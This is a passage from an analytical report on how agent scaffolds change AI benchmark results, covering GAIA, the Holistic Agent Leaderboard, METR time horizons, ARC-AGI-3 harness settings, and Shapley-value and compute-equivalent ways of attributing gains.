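The evidence that the planner-actor-rater scaffold suits Opus particularly well is weaker. When the affected runs are excluded, the scaffold multiplied Opus's odds of success by 3.3 and GPT-5.5's by 1.2. When those runs are counted as failures, the factors are 1.5 and 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

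The choice of scaffold can change which model appears best. On Level 2, GPT-5.5 came first in the ReAct loop, Opus in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Gemini in the planner-executor scaffold. Opus went from 21 points behind GPT-5.5 to 6 points ahead, although it stays 8 points behind if the affected runs count as failures.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similar changes in a larger collection of results, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It records the accuracy and cost of AI agents on benchmarks that include software engineering, web browsing and scientific reasoning. Their 2026 analysis covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The leaderboard typically runs a model on each benchmark with both a specialist scaffold made for that benchmark and a generalist scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python.

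Switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one, Open Deep Research, raised some models' scores on GAIA and lowered others'. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialist scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. The models ranked in largely the same order with both scaffolds on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the order changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

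Other evidence suggests that rankings are more stable. Starace cites a study by Franck Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Changing scaffolds made absolute scores harder to predict, but the rank order remained stable. The two findings are compatible if rank changes occur mainly between closely matched models. In the GAIA experiment, only the top three models changed places, while Sonnet came fourth and Haiku last with every scaffold. A leaderboard that uses a single scaffold may therefore separate strong models from weak ones quite well but still rank the wrong model first.

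Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing a model in the scaffold people will actually use if the goal is to predict how it will perform in use. If the goal is to find the most it can do, they recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Giving every model the same scaffold isn't neutral for this second goal, since it favours whichever models happen to suit it.

### The same accuracy for a hundredth of the cost

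A scaffold can also change the cost of reaching a given score. Gundlach and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a fixed level of AI performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of that progress.

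These comparisons use plots of accuracy against cost, in which each scaffold's line shows the best accuracy it achieved at each price. Points on the same line can come from different models, so part of a saving may come from switching to a cheaper model that becomes good enough in the specialist scaffold, as well as from running the same model more efficiently. A customer who can choose both the model and the scaffold would benefit either way.

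Savings this large are far from typical. Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that specialist scaffolds may be fitted so closely to their benchmarks that they would do worse on other tasks.

Starace found much smaller differences on GAIA. On Level 2, a correct answer from Gemini cost $0.23 with the planner-executor scaffold and $0.41 with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The most expensive combination, Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, cost $1.20, only about five times as much as the cheapest, even though the model also changed.

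More tool calls didn't bring more accuracy either. Averaged over the five models, the ReAct loop made 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, compared with 9 for the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 6 for the planner-executor scaffold. Yet it had the lowest score for every model except Haiku. When a tool call failed partway through, the model still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the ReAct loop, compared with 57% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 51% with the planner-executor scaffold.

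### Two ways of dividing the variation

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the differences on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used a regression to predict the logarithm of the odds of success from known facts about each result. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps gains near 100% from looking too small.

They began with a regression that used only the benchmark and the logarithm of the price as predictors. Its adjusted R², which corrects for the number of terms, was 0.519, so it explained roughly half the variation in results. They then added either the model or the scaffold as a predictor. Adding the scaffold improved the regression more, so they concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. Adding both in sequence gave similar results in either order.

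The main weakness is that most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. If a specialist scaffold has a high average score, the scaffold may be good or its benchmark may be easy. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by entering the benchmark into the regression first, so that only differences within a benchmark were attributed to the scaffold. The correction is sensible, but it can't show how a specialist scaffold would do on any other task.

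The data also probably make the scaffolds' share look larger, relative to the models' share, than it would in a balanced experiment. A scaffold that appears on only one benchmark has its own term in the regression, and that term can capture an advantage specific to that benchmark. Each model, however, has a single term for all the benchmarks, so if a model is excellent at scientific programming and poor at web browsing, the regression treats most of that difference as unexplained.

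Controlling for price also affects the result, because better models often cost more and the price variable may absorb part of their advantage. The regression therefore compares how well models and scaffolds explain performance at a given price, not performance regardless of price. The choice of baseline has a large effect too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

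A balanced experiment runs every model in every scaffold on every task. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, from a project called Corral. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b in two scaffolds. The tasks came from eight scientific domains and ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying the ions in an unknown sample. Across more than 25,000 runs, the scaffold made very little difference.

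Ríos-García and colleagues gave the models separate sets of questions to estimate how well each one could reason in each domain. They then used these estimates, along with the domain, the scope of the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability, which they treat as the model's share, accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their formula explained. The domain and scope of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

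Consistent with this, the raw scores differed more between models than between scaffolds in nearly every domain. A ceiling on scores can't fully explain this, because even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two domains.

### Why the two answers differ

The Corral scaffolds were much more alike than those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One was a ReAct loop and the other a loop with structured tool calls, and both gave the model the same standard tools. The leaderboard compares specialist scaffolds with a generalist one that can differ from them in tools, prompts and memory. Each comparison measures only the effect of the differences between the scaffolds it includes.

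The models in Corral, though, varied widely. Its GPT-4o version was from August 2024 and its Claude Sonnet 4.5 version from September 2025. A wider range of models increases the share of the variance due to the model, even if the scaffolds' effects stay the same.

Suppose one model scores 40 points higher than another, and one scaffold adds 4 points to both. With equal numbers of runs, the variance due to each factor is the square of half the difference it makes. That is 400 for the model and 4 for the scaffold, so the scaffold accounts for 1% of their sum. If we replace the weaker model with one only 10 points behind the stronger, the model's variance falls to 25 and the scaffold's share rises to 14%, even though the scaffold still adds 4 points.

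Each analysis also allows more flexibility in the factor to which it gives the larger share. Gundlach and colleagues' regression gives most scaffolds a benchmark-specific term but each model only a general one. Ríos-García and colleagues estimate each model's ability separately for each domain, but apparently make no such adjustment for the scaffold.

Neither percentage applies to AI systems in general. The Corral result is a cleaner test of whether scaffolds perform differently, because every model used both scaffolds, but it compares only two similar loops. Gundlach and colleagues cover a range of scaffolds closer to what a customer might choose from, but their study design makes it hard to trust the exact share of the score attributed to the scaffold.

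Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix the weaknesses they found in the models' scientific reasoning. They gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two correct steps improved results on one routine workflow, but on tasks where agents had to form and test hypotheses, they improved only when the record contained almost the entire solution.

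This is good evidence that a few opening steps aren't enough to fix poor scientific reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that another scaffold could help. For example, ignoring evidence was one of the agents' most common faults, and none of them had a separate rater to challenge its conclusions.

### Time horizons in commercial coding agents

The evaluator METR summarises ability at software tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results:

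P = σ(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)

where *t* is the human time, *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which P is one half, which is 2^(*a*/*b*).

On this scale, a scaffold's effect is expressed as a multiple of the model's time horizon. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A scaffold that doubles the model's odds on every task would raise its horizon to two hours and its success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 67%.

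Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always represent equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

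METR has mostly used two general-purpose scaffolds for these measurements, a ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe is loosely inspired by Starace's planner-actor-rater scaffold but works differently. Before every action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare them. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Readers had asked whether METR was underestimating models by not using the developers' own coding agents. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Code with the ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex agent with Triframe for GPT-5. Neither commercial agent produced a significantly longer time horizon.

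METR judged the difference by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test results at random many times and recalculating the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, almost the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which if anything favours Triframe, but a difference of this size could plausibly be due to chance.

The token budget doesn't seem to explain the result. METR allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, regardless of scaffold. Because Opus's results in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, METR reran that test with 32 million tokens, and the estimated time horizon barely changed.

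The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage because developers built them for people who check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers.

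METR also had to correct some results because its scoring code rejected right answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. It thinks minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make the agents moderately better.

METR rightly concludes only that the choice of scaffold does not make a huge difference to these models' time horizons, since a null result like this can miss a moderate effect. METR accepts that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might do much better than GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Even a smaller increase could matter to someone deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

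Earlier measurements support the same conclusion. METR had tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvements. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error. This is weaker evidence about scaffolds because the tasks changed as well as the software.

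Analysis choices can also produce noticeable differences. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The results had become more sensitive to such choices as models solved more of the tasks. A difference of a few per cent between two scaffolds would mean little on this measure.

### The conditions behind METR's recent figures

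METR varies the scaffold and budget between models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it ran most earlier models about eight times on each task, in a scaffold called modular-public that is very similar to a ReAct loop. In its more recent procedure, staff first use a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for the model, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and to fix any obvious problems. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on tokens and time, and check afterwards whether the token budget was large enough.

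*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations of how well public models do work relevant to AI research. If METR followed its usual procedure, it measured each model's time horizon in a scaffold chosen to suit that model, with a token budget that staff had checked. This is a reasonable way to look for a model's best performance, but two models' time horizons may come from different scaffolds, so part of the difference between them could be due to how well METR matched each model with a scaffold.

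The effort behind this matching can vary too. Starace notes that, for its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest. METR treated its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

### Reconciling large effects with no effect

The quality of the weaker scaffold explains much of the disagreement. METR compared commercial agents with scaffolds that already let a model run commands, see the results and try again. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each commercial agent was compared with the general-purpose scaffold that seemed to suit its model. A better scaffold helps little if the existing one already lets the agent do everything the task requires. The software-repair results follow the same pattern, with large gains when GPT-4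 Turbo first got an agent loop and small ones when strong models moved between competent loops.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the tasks. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a command line gives the model access to almost everything it needs. Many GAIA questions require information from the web, so it matters more whether the scaffold provides a search tool or a browser. A result from one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

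An average over several models can also hide large effects on individual ones. In Starace's Level 2 results, switching from the planner-actor-rater scaffold to the planner-executor scaffold lowered the five models' average score by only about 3 points, but Gemini gained 11 points and Haiku lost 26, which was half its score.

Finally, a scaffold can save a lot of money without making a model more capable. METR measures what a model can do with a generous budget, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much performance a customer gets for a given price. Two scaffolds could give the same time horizon even if one used ten times as many tokens, as long as both stayed within the limit.

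Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score depends heavily on the first. This takes little work compared with developing a new test, and would have shown that Opus's low ReAct score on GAIA depended on the scaffold. But the alternative has to differ in ways that matter for the task. Two similar loops that lack the same tool would give the same low score, and their agreement would make it look more reliable than it was.

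## ARC-AGI-3: two scores for the same model

Most of the scaffolds compared so far differed both in their tools and in how they organised the work. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two scaffolds that offered no tools. The scaffolds differed in how much of its earlier work the model could see when it chose its next move. Its best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

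### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Quick reactions don't help, because the game waits for each move. The designers also avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

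ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, keeps 55 for a competition, and uses the other 55 to test companies' models. It calls this last group semi-private because it has to send the games to the companies' servers. The scores below are for the semi-private games unless stated otherwise.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. All the games can therefore be solved by some people, but not necessarily by most people. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

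### What the score rewards

The score rewards finishing levels in few moves. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves, *h*, among the testers who finished it. An agent that finishes in *a* moves earns (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%. If *h* is 10, an agent that takes 20 moves earns 25%. In official runs, the scaffold stops the agent at 5*h* moves, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%.

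Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, which gives a five-level game a total weight of 15. An agent that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it took twice as many moves on each of those levels, it would score 10%. The final result is the average over all the games.

An agent could therefore finish every level of every game and still score 62.7% by taking about 26% more moves than people do, so the score is not the share of games solved. In practice, unfinished levels probably explain most low scores, because ARC Prize found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

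The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for as long as its budget allows without being penalized. Any scaffold that saves it from repeating an experiment will raise its score.

### From under 1% to 38%

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that their successors scored 0.18% (Opus 4.7) and 0.43% (GPT-5.5).

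Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold that let a model search its own history of moves with Python. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that reading the grid wasn't the obstacle, and that gains from a hand-built scaffold don't carry over to games its designers haven't seen.

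By July, scores had reached 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI was puzzled by its model's low score and examined some of the attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

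The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores come from different scaffolds and apparently from different games, since 38.3% is a public-set score and 30.2% is from the official leaderboard. Even in the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. Scores on one set can't be reliably converted to scores on the other, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

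### What the model can carry from one move to the next

Suppose that on its twelfth move a model works out that stepping on a blue square opens a gate, and plans an eight-move route through it. In the setup that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, the following happens:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the current frame, and a record of earlier frames and replies.
2. The model reasons privately, discovers what the blue square does and plans the route.
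3. The model writes a reply that ends with one move. It can add notes, and the original instructions state that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn".
4. The scaffold makes the move and stores the reply, but the private reasoning is lost.
5. On the thirteenth move, the model sees its earlier reply. If it wrote down the rule and the route, it can carry on. If it wrote only "right", it has to work them out again.

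The official scaffold that OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold no more than 42 full frames. One level of a public game called vc33 takes people about 50 moves. A model that needed as many moves would lose what it had learned at the start of the level before reaching the end, unless it kept copying that information into new notes.

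With the Provider Adapter harness, the model receives the frame and reasons in the same way, but afterwards the steps change:

1. The model replies with a move, and the provider's system keeps the private reasoning together with the reply.
2. On the next call, the model receives that reasoning again along with the new frame. In OpenAI's version, the scaffold only has to pass on an identifier for the previous response.
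3. When the conversation gets too long, compaction replaces it with a condensed version and play continues.

With the Provider Adapter, the model still has the rule and the route on the thirteenth move, whether or not it wrote them down. However, ARC Prize knows less about what the model is working from than it does with the Standard harness, where it can read every note carried forward, because it can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

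### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort in both setups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
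| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Of the two famous scores, 62.7% is from the maximum-effort row and 99.9% is from the high-effort row. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so differences of about a point within the Provider Adapter column mean little.

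The gap is widest at low effort. With the Standard harness, a model that hasn't written good notes must work out the game again on every move, and at low effort it does little thinking on each one. With the Provider Adapter, it can work out a rule once and keep using it, so extra effort on later moves adds almost nothing.

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper in every row. At high effort, it scored 45 points higher for less than half the price. Part of the saving could come from finishing games instead of continuing to act without solving them, but the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and ran 3.66 times as fast on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both setups solved. People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

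In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with its private reasoning turned off works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. If so, a little private reasoning can be worse than none, because the scaffold deletes that reasoning along with the conclusions in it.

The same row suggests that preserved reasoning accounts for only part of the uplift. With little or no private reasoning to preserve, Astra still gained 61.5 points from the Provider Adapter, most likely because of compaction. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Constantin also warns that a popular comparison, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's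 7.8%, mixes the two setups. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Since the setup was the same, this large improvement must come mostly from the model, so the article's title overstates the harness's role.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes testers who gave up on a level, which makes it harder to beat.

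In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The new model gained 7.6 points in the Standard harness but only 0.1 in the Provider Adapter, where scores were already close to 100%. The Standard harness can therefore still separate OpenAI's best models, whether or not it measures their ability well.

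### Equal conditions or normal conditions

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies. Every model gets the same minimal interface, so no company gains from having written better memory software. The setup also contains all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Another advantage is that people can read the model's notes. Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand it had invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to moving parts.

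OpenAI replies that a model shouldn't be judged by how it performs without its own reasoning. It trains its models to reason privately and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and it runs them the same way in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. A test that removes the reasoning runs the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that customers would have no reason to choose.

The comparison with human testers also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure as far as it can, and the human testers could remember what they had been thinking after each key press. They had no scratch pad, but they needed one much less because they had working memory.

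Some developers presumably do impose this handicap on their own products by accident, and would get better results for less money if they fixed it. OpenAI advises developers to stop using an older interface, Chat Completions, and says it has previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped the reasoning.

A common interface doesn't guarantee equal conditions either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If it did, some of Opus 5's 22-point lead in July may have come from the difference in interfaces. Even when the interface is identical, deleting private reasoning hurts a model that reasons privately more than one that writes its reasoning in the reply.

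A weakness of the Provider Adapter is that outsiders must trust the provider. A company could run code or consult other models behind its interface, and an evaluator might not be able to tell. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledged in its first rules that models might already be using their own tools in this way.

The Standard score is a reasonable measure of how well a model keeps notes under a tight constraint, which is a useful skill because any sufficiently long task will outgrow a model's context. But it underestimates a model's ability to learn an unfamiliar game, and adding a fixed amount would not correct it because the shortfall differs between models and between effort levels.

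### How ARC Prize's rules changed

At launch, ARC Prize said its official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. It was worried about overfitting, in which a system does well because its designers prepared it for the test. To show how easy this is on the public games, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. It has never accepted public-set scores for the official leaderboard.

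Scaffold builders reported their own scores on a separate community leaderboard. The May rules, quoted in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, required entries to be general-purpose and reproducible. ARC Prize's own entry adapted an agent called OpenClaw and gave it memory and code execution. The entry scored 5.2% on the public games and cost $2,912.

ARC Prize later stopped displaying self-reported scores, which its *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard* calls "untrustworthy by design". The leaderboard now shows scores only for entries that ARC Prize has verified. Entrants must publish their code and contribute at least one new idea.

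Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold, while the official score is 30.16%. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that learns games by writing programs, explains that ARC Prize does not release games beyond the 25 public ones for general use. Strands therefore probably used the public games, which its developers could study beforehand. The result may be genuine, but it is weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do in that scaffold on games nobody had seen.

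After OpenAI's July experiment, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet set a new rule that allowed general settings if the provider offered them to every customer and hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3. The rule still excluded scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. Chollet accepted that companies with different settings might not be on equal terms, as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

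In September ARC Prize put this into practice by publishing both of Astra's results with labels. Its current policy keeps the two setups separate and turns off code execution and web search by default. Search could leak the semi-private games to the web. Any tool ARC Prize allows must be listed in the published configuration. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, although all of Astra's runs cost more.

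Systems built specially for the games can still enter ARC Prize's annual competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. That score isn't comparable with Astra's, because the competition uses different games and entries must run offline.

Chollet's rule classifies a scaffold by why someone built it, not by what it does. It permits a memory feature that a provider sells to everyone, but not the same feature written by hand for these games. This is a sensible defence against overfitting, but a provider could still tune a general feature with the benchmark in mind, now that providers know how much memory matters there.

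### Whether kept reasoning is a tool

Kept reasoning doesn't fit the definition of a tool, because the model generated all of it. Using it doesn't require a call, and it gives the model no new information.

In another ARC Prize experiment, by contrast, a scaffold called PRO-LONG let Astra run its own code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game. These programs ran searches and returned answers that the model had not produced itself, so the interpreter was a tool in the same sense as the one that did Codex's arithmetic.

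Every scaffold determines what the model sees on each call, so deleting the model's reasoning is as much a design choice as keeping it. This weakens a possible objection that memory is the scaffold's job and kept reasoning is therefore outside help. The Standard harness also lets the model use its private reasoning until the end of each move. If the games accepted ten moves in one reply, the same reasoning could guide all ten. What the harness deletes therefore depends on how the game is divided into calls, which is unrelated to the model's ability.

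Kept reasoning is therefore better seen as part of how the model normally works, at least for models whose developers trained them to rely on it. Similarly, Codex looked far worse at arithmetic when it had nowhere to write its intermediate values, and few people would call the space to write them a tool.

Compaction is harder to classify. If the tested model writes the condensed version itself, compaction resembles the note-taking that the Standard harness requires, except that the provider's software controls when it happens. If another model or program selects what to keep, the tested model gets outside help with one of the hardest parts of a long game. ARC Prize expected ideas like this to move from outside scaffolds into providers' own systems. Its example is chain-of-thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

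The Provider Adapter turns on retained reasoning and compaction together, as did OpenAI's July experiment, so neither result shows how much each feature contributed. Running Astra with each feature on by itself would help measure their separate effects.

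## Whether the added ability belongs to the model or to the scaffold

ARC Prize used the same GPT-6 Astra weights for both of its scores, so the 37-point difference came from changing the scaffold. But the scaffold can't play the games by itself, and the same change would do nothing for a model too weak to work out any of the rules. Because the gain depended on both the model and the scaffold, it is hard to say how much of it belongs to either.

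### Dividing a joint gain

Suppose a weak model and a strong model take the same test, first bare and then in a scaffold, with these invented scores:

| | Bare | With scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Strong model | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Gain from stronger model | 10 | 40 | |

The strong model with the scaffold scores 60 points higher than the weak model without it. If an evaluator upgrades the model first, the stronger model adds 10 points and the scaffold then adds 50. If the evaluator adds the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 20 points and the stronger model then adds 40. Both sets of measurements are correct, and the scores provide no basis for preferring either order.

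The usual compromise is the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding each contributor over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to divide a team's reward among several AI agents. In the invented example, the model gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points and the scaffold gets (50 + 20)/2 = 35.

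The stronger model alone would add only 10 points, and the scaffold alone only 20. The remaining 30 appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two. The Shapley value is a rule for fair division, and no experiment could show that it is the right rule.

The shares are useful for bookkeeping because they add up to the total, but they don't predict the effect of changing the system. Removing the scaffold from the strong model lowers the score by 50 points, not 35, and replacing the strong model with the weak one while keeping the scaffold lowers it by 40, not 25. The shares also depend on the starting point. An evaluator who started from the bare strong model would credit the scaffold with all 50 points of the gain and the model with none.

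*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a calculation of this kind for an 8-billion-parameter model tested with all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts. On 100 GSM8K questions, tool use got 19.4 points of credit, reflection 6.5, structured reasoning 2.3, memory 1.5 and planning −5.7. These add up to 24.0, which is also the score with all five parts on, so the model must have scored about zero with all of them off. Even Codex got 19.7% when it had to answer without writing out any working. Some of the credit for tool use may therefore come from getting the model to produce a usable answer at all.

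The best combination there used only tools, reasoning and reflection, and scored 43%. Adding memory to tools and reflection raised the score by five points, but adding it to all three parts lowered the score by one. Differences this small could be due to chance on 100 questions, but they illustrate a general weakness of the Shapley value. It averages over many combinations that nobody would use, so it is a poor guide to which parts to include.

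Parts of a scaffold can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) measured the effects of four parts of an agent's prompt by adding each alone and removing each from the full set. The gain from all four together was far below the sum of their separate gains, and one part accounted for nearly all of the combined gain. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends stating what a component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses, which is more useful than giving it a single percentage of the credit.

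### Pricing a scaffold in training compute

Another approach is to ask how much it would cost to get the same improvement from a better model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute *C*, and measure its score *p* without the enhancement.
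2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

If a scaffold gives a model the same score as an unscaffolded model trained with five times the compute, its gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments. When a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, they took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound. In other cases, they fitted a curve of score against compute and found where it reached *p*\*.

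Davidson and colleagues express the gain from Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to use tools, as an equivalent increase in training compute. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 21 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those problems at more than 20. Teaching GPT-J to use the tools took only about 0.1% of its original training compute. The same training brought no significant improvement on translation, so the gain there was about 1.

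The case also shows how easily the method can misattribute a gain. Even with its tools switched off, Toolformer slightly outscored GPT-3 on the ASDiv problems. By the same reasoning, the extra training alone was worth more than a 20-fold increase in compute. GPT-J and GPT-3 also came from different developers, which Davidson and colleagues list as a source of error.

Across the methods surveyed, most gains exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20. The one-off training typically cost less than 1% as much as training the original model. Besides tools and scaffolds, the survey covered better prompts, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on better data.

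The 1% figure also leaves out the cost of running the system. One method has a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model, the verifier, pick the best. Its gain was more than 26, but it multiplied the cost of each answer by about 200. LATS, an agent with a gain of more than 10 on a coding test, multiplied the cost by about 80. These methods partly replace computation during training with computation during use.

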